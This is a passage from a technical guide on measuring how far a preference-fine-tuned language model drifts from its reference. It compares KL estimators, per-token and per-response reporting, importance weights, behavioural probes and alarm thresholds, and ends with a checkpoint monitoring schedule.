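E_μ[ log( π_ref(y|x) / π_θ(y|x) ) ] = KL(μ‖π_θ) − KL(μ‖π_ref),

which is how much further the trained policy is from μ than the reference was. This can be negative. If μ always wrote the first response, the result for A would be −0.41 nats, because A has moved closer to μ while moving away from the reference. Developers who see a value near zero therefore cannot conclude that the policy has stayed near the reference.

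*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses the variance of the log-ratios instead of their average. When two models are both close to the source of the text, the variance of their log-ratio over that text is approximately twice the KL divergence between them. Calculating the variance needs no new samples, but it detects displacement poorly because subtracting the mean removes any change that all the stored responses share. If the log contains only the first two responses, in the same proportions for both policies, A and B have exactly the same variance.

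### Estimating reverse KL from new samples

Developers who kept the reference can periodically estimate reverse KL by sampling new responses from the trained model and scoring them under both it and the reference. They should sample at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, because other settings change the distribution that the responses come from.

With r = π_ref(y|x) / π_θ(y|x), Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three quantities to average over the samples:

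k1 = −log r,

k2 = ½ (log r)²,

k3 = (r − 1) − log r.

The plain log-ratio, k1 = −log r with r = π_ref/π_θ, follows directly from the definition of reverse KL. It is unbiased, but single values are often negative, and so is the average of a small sample when the drift is slight. The k3 estimator adds r − 1 to k1. Over samples from the policy, the expected value of r is the sum of π_θ · π_ref/π_θ, which is 1, so the added term leaves the expected value of the estimate unchanged. k3 is also never negative, because log r is never greater than r − 1.

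Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. The last column, calculated from the standard deviations, gives the number of samples needed for a standard error of 10%.

| True KL | Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation of one sample, relative to the true KL | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | k1 | 0 | 20 | 40,000 |
| 0.005 | k2 | 0.2% | 1.42 | 200 |
| 0.005 | k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 200 |
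| 0.5 | k1 | 0 | 2 | 400 |
| 0.5 | k2 | 25% | 1.73 | 300 |
| 0.5 | k3 | 0 | 1.7 | 290 |

At a KL of 0.005, k3 needs about 200 times fewer samples than k1. At 0.5 it has little advantage, and with larger drift it can be much worse than k1. In the three-response example, the standard deviation of one sample is as follows.

| Policy | Reverse KL | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
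| B | 1.95 | 1.14 | 3.55 |

Policy B writes the second response 1% of the time and the reference writes it 40% of the time, so r is 40 and k3 is about 35. A small batch will probably miss this response, making the estimate too low, but a batch that includes it can make the estimate far too high.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same problem in a real model. They trained GPT-2 with DPO to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the k1 estimates averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while the k3 estimates averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trained model occasionally wrote a negative review that the original model was much more likely to write, which made r very large.

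Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability. Missing the rare responses with a large r would also lower the average, but by at most 1 nat relative to k1, because r cannot be negative. They also note that k3 is unbiased only if the policy can still produce everything the reference can. If the policy had stopped producing responses that made up 30% of the reference's output, the average of r would be 0.7 and k3 would be 0.3 nats too low. Responses too rare to appear in the sample have the same effect.

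Calculating k3 for each token and summing the results avoids the largest ratios. For example, if r is 1.05 at each of 200 tokens, the ratio for the whole response and its k3 are both about 17,000, but the token k3 values sum to only 0.24. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* that summing either k1 or k3 over tokens gives an unbiased estimate of the KL for whole responses, provided the responses come from the current policy.

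Amini and colleagues calculate the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every position of a sampled response and add up the results. This method, known as Rao–Blackwellization, gives an unbiased estimate that is never negative and has no more variance than k1. In their experiment, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, a reduction that would otherwise take about twice as many samples. It needs each model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, not just the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens.

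The plain estimator is adequate for detecting drift of several nats. For small changes, token-level k3 or the exact token calculation is better.

On stored text, or any other tokens the current policy did not sample, k3 is still a non-negative measure of difference but no longer estimates KL in either direction, according to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. For policy B, averaging k3 over the reference's responses gives 17.6 nats, while the reverse KL is 1.95 and the forward KL is 2.40.

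### Reporting KL per response and per token

KL for a whole response is summed over its tokens, so it can rise just because responses have become longer. Dividing by the number of tokens makes short and long responses comparable, but it can hide both small, widespread changes and large, isolated ones. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token looks negligible but adds up to 2 nats over 2,000 tokens. A change of 10 nats at a single token adds only 0.02 to the average of a 500-token response, even if that token determines whether the model refuses a request.

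Developers need KL per response, KL per token and the average response length. If KL per response doubles while KL per token stays level, the responses have probably become longer. If both double and the length does not change, the model's next-token probabilities have moved further from the reference policy's.

Anyone reporting drift also needs to state which model the policy is compared with. In the experiments by Zhang and Zhang, the average log-ratio between the policy and its reference was 6.0 nats when the reference stayed fixed and 0.6 nats when a newer copy replaced it every 160 updates. The run lasted 8,000 updates, but the lower figure covers only the change since the last replacement.

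Developers cannot detect drift smaller than the numerical error in their measurements. Zhang and Zhang note that the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities even with the same weights. Scoring every sample under both the starting model and the trained model with the same software removes most of this error. Developers can measure the remaining error by comparing the starting model with itself.

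### Measuring KL and penalizing it

A training log can show an accurate KL even when the KL penalty does nothing to reduce it. An estimator may be right on average while the gradient the software derives from it is wrong, because the software treats the sampled responses as fixed and ignores that changing the policy also changes which responses it generates.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) works out the consequences for each token when the estimator is part of the loss.

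| Estimator in the loss | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reverse KL | Zero |
| k2 | Biased | Gradient of reverse KL |
| k3 | Reverse KL | Gradient of forward KL |

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on maths problems with the KL estimator k1 or k3 either in the loss or subtracted from the reward. Only k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for whole responses, and training with it was stable. Training became unstable at several penalty strengths with k1 in the loss, and collapsed with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k3 in the loss, GRPO's usual choice, despite the biased gradient.

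Hybrid Preference Optimization, the method by Song and colleagues that adds a KL penalty to DPO, avoids the problem by multiplying the gradient of each sample's log-probability by the log-ratio, which it treats as a constant. This gives the correct gradient on average.

### Detecting drift without a reference

Developers who kept neither a cache nor the old model can still test the current model, but they can detect a change only if someone recorded earlier results on the same tests.

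One way to detect drift is to track the log-likelihood the model assigns to a fixed collection of text, such as encyclopedia articles, code and conversations. If the log-likelihood falls, the model has become worse at predicting that kind of text. New behaviour has little effect on this measure, as on the likelihood terms in some reference-free losses. A model that moves half its probability to something new may lose only 0.69 nats per document. Tests on text without chat formatting may also miss changes that occur only in conversation.

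Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but averaging several of them can hide a loss. Song and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO and tested it before and after.

| Test | Before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks | 65.07 | 65.34 |
| School maths, one of the five | 74.91 | 73.62 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 8.31 | 8.08 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 7.89 | 7.41 |

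MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Scores fell most in the second turn, which the five other benchmarks do not test. The experiment does not show whether the difference would persist over repeated runs.

Behavioural probes are fixed prompts that developers use to count how often a model behaves in a particular way, such as refusing unsafe requests, giving in when a user objects to a correct answer, replying in the wrong language or failing to end its response. A probe for refusals would have shown the drop that Razin and colleagues observed.

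Probes can detect only changes in behaviour that someone thought to measure, and detecting small changes requires many prompts. With 400 prompts and a refusal rate of 80%, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so a fall of 5 points between two such measurements on separate samples could still be chance.

### What importance weights can warn about

If developers know the log-probabilities under the policy μ that wrote the stored responses, they can calculate an importance weight w = π_θ/μ for each response. Cached reference values serve this purpose only if the reference wrote the data. The observed effective sample size is

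n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

and the average weight should be close to 1. A low value of either is a warning that the stored responses no longer represent the policy.

Suppose a log of nine responses from the reference contains the first response five times, the second four times and the third never.

| Policy | Average weight | Observed effective sample size | Expected effective sample size of nine typical responses |
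|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| B | 0.07 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

The observed effective sample size is the same for both policies because multiplying every weight by a common factor does not change it. Only the average weight shows that B has shifted probability away from the sampled responses.

Both checks can miss a smaller move. Suppose the probability of one kind of response rises from one in a million under the reference to 5%, while the other responses keep their old proportions. A log of 1,000 old responses will almost certainly contain none of this kind. Every observed weight is then 0.95, and the observed effective sample size is the full 1,000. The true value of 1 + χ² is about 2,500, so the log is worth less than one direct sample. In a real run, the weights would also vary for other reasons. If their standard deviation were 2, the standard error of the average would be 0.06,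 so an average of 0.95 would look normal.

Using the weights to estimate reverse KL from old responses does not solve this problem. A common estimator normalizes the weights to v_i = w_i / Σw and calculates

Σ v_i · log( n · v_i ).

This estimate cannot exceed log n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 responses, so a sample of that size could not have shown the 44.9 nats that Song and colleagues measured after DPO. For the nine responses above, it gives 0.17 nats for both A and B. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives examples in which the expected value of a self-normalized estimate rises towards the true KL as the sample grows, so a small sample understates the drift.

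A low effective sample size does not prove that training is harming the model. Zhang and Zhang trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a fixed pool of its own earlier answers. By 160 updates, the effective sample size of a block of 2,048 responses had fallen to about two or less, but the model's score on a maths test had risen from 33.0% to 59.3%. The score peaked at 59.8% after 240 updates and fell to 48.3% by 400. The warning came before this decline, but a developer who had stopped training when the effective sample size first fell would have missed much of the improvement.

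### How averages hide rare changes

If training has moved the policy by 20 nats on 0.1% of prompts and not at all on the rest, the average KL is only 0.02 nats. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of the affected prompts. Even if it contains one, sampling noise can hide that prompt's contribution to the average. If single log-ratios have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error over 1,000 responses is about 0.03 nats.

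Sorting prompts into groups helps when developers can guess where changes might occur. For example, a separate average for Welsh prompts would reveal that a model had stopped answering in Welsh. Useful groups include other languages, code, maths, long documents, unsafe requests and ordinary conversation. Unused prompts from the training topic also need their own group because KL on them can predict forgetting elsewhere, though not reliably.

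Training logs often cover an even narrower range than the training prompts. Zhang and Zhang took measurements only on prompts whose eight sampled answers included both right and wrong ones, since the others carry no signal from the answer checker. If a model lost all ability to solve a problem, that problem would drop out of the measurements.

Tail statistics can reveal changes outside the groups that developers chose to measure. For each checkpoint, developers can record the highest 1% of log-ratios, both per response and per token, and read the responses in which they occur. DPO with a small β changes a few tokens far more than the rest, so an average over the whole vocabulary would mostly reflect the tokens that hardly changed.

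A high log-ratio can be harmless. For example, a new greeting may produce one in every response. No statistic can reveal a response that was never sampled. If the policy writes something harmful once in 1,000 answers to a particular prompt, four samples from that prompt will miss it 99.6% of the time. Finding it would require thousands of samples, or prompts designed to provoke it.

### Thresholds from repeated runs

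A KL estimate varies slightly with the responses sampled from a checkpoint. It also varies between training runs, because a different random seed produces a different model. Developers can measure the sampling variation by repeating the estimate on the same checkpoint with new responses, and the variation between runs by retraining with different seeds.

Song and colleagues' three DPO runs with Pythia 1.4B averaged 44.9 nats of reverse KL, with a standard deviation of 1.29 nats. A limit three standard deviations above the average would be about 49 nats, but it should be provisional because three runs give only a rough idea of the variation.

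Such a limit detects unusual runs, which may not be the harmful ones. If every run drifts too far, the limit will allow the usual amount of drift. A better method is to let a few pilot runs continue too long on purpose, note the KL at which benchmark scores or behavioural probes begin to get worse, and set the limit below it. Developers need new pilot runs when they change the model, the loss or the data, because the same KL can then correspond to a different amount of damage.

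Running many separate checks also causes false alarms. If each of 40 independent measurements has a 1% chance of crossing its limit by accident at each checkpoint, at least one will do so at 33% of checkpoints. Repeating the failed measurement on new samples before stopping training removes most of these alarms.

### A monitoring procedure

The following procedure combines these measurements. The numbers suit a run of about 500 steps on 60,000 pairs, and developers should adjust them after pilot runs.

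Before training, developers should:

1. Save the starting checkpoint with its tokenizer and chat template, and the base model too if they want to preserve its behaviour.
2. Cache the reference's log-probability for every token of the stored responses, including a few thousand pairs that they will not train on. For 60,000 pairs of 300-token responses, this takes about 150 MB. If the model that wrote the responses is available, they should cache its log-probabilities as well.
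3. Choose ten groups of 100 prompts, with at most two groups from the training topic. The starting model should answer each prompt four times, and the developers should save the answers and their log-probabilities. These answers later give an estimate of forward KL on prompts outside the dataset.
4. Record the starting model's results on benchmarks and behavioural probes, repeating the probes to find out how much they vary.
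5. Set a KL limit for each group and the largest acceptable fall for each probe.

The schedule below puts half of the checkpoints in the first quarter of the run, because Rafailov and colleagues found that the best model sometimes appeared that early.

| When | What to measure | What to do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first update | Log-ratios of the stored responses, which should be zero if the reference is the starting model | Do not start until the cause is known |
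| Every 10 steps | Average log-ratios of preferred and rejected responses, separately | If the preferred responses keep losing probability, run the next two checks at once |
| Steps 15, 30, 60, 120, 240, 360 and 480 | Reverse KL per response and per token in each group, forward KL on the saved answers, response length and the highest 1% of log-ratios | Stop if reverse KL in any group exceeds its limit on two separate sets of samples |
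| The same steps | Behavioural probes and a few short benchmarks | Stop if a result falls by more than the acceptable amount and a second sample confirms it |
| After the last step | All benchmarks, and a larger set of samples for people to read | Return to the last checkpoint that passed |

Each full check generates 4,000 new responses, or about 1.2 million tokens at 300 tokens per response. Seven checks generate about a quarter as many tokens as the run trains on in one pass. Developers who need to generate fewer tokens can test fewer checkpoints before they drop any prompt groups, because a later check can still find a change that persists, but every check will miss changes in the groups it leaves out.

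Developers should look more closely or collect new training data if preferred log-probabilities fall, the effective sample size is low or the average weight is far from 1, but they should not stop a run for these signs alone. They should stop it after a confirmed breach of a KL limit, even if every benchmark has improved, because the limit is meant to catch changes that the benchmarks do not test. They can then read the responses with the highest log-ratios. If the change is harmless, they can raise the limit and resume from the saved checkpoint. Otherwise, they should return to the last checkpoint that passed and continue with a lower learning rate, a larger β or a KL penalty on new samples.
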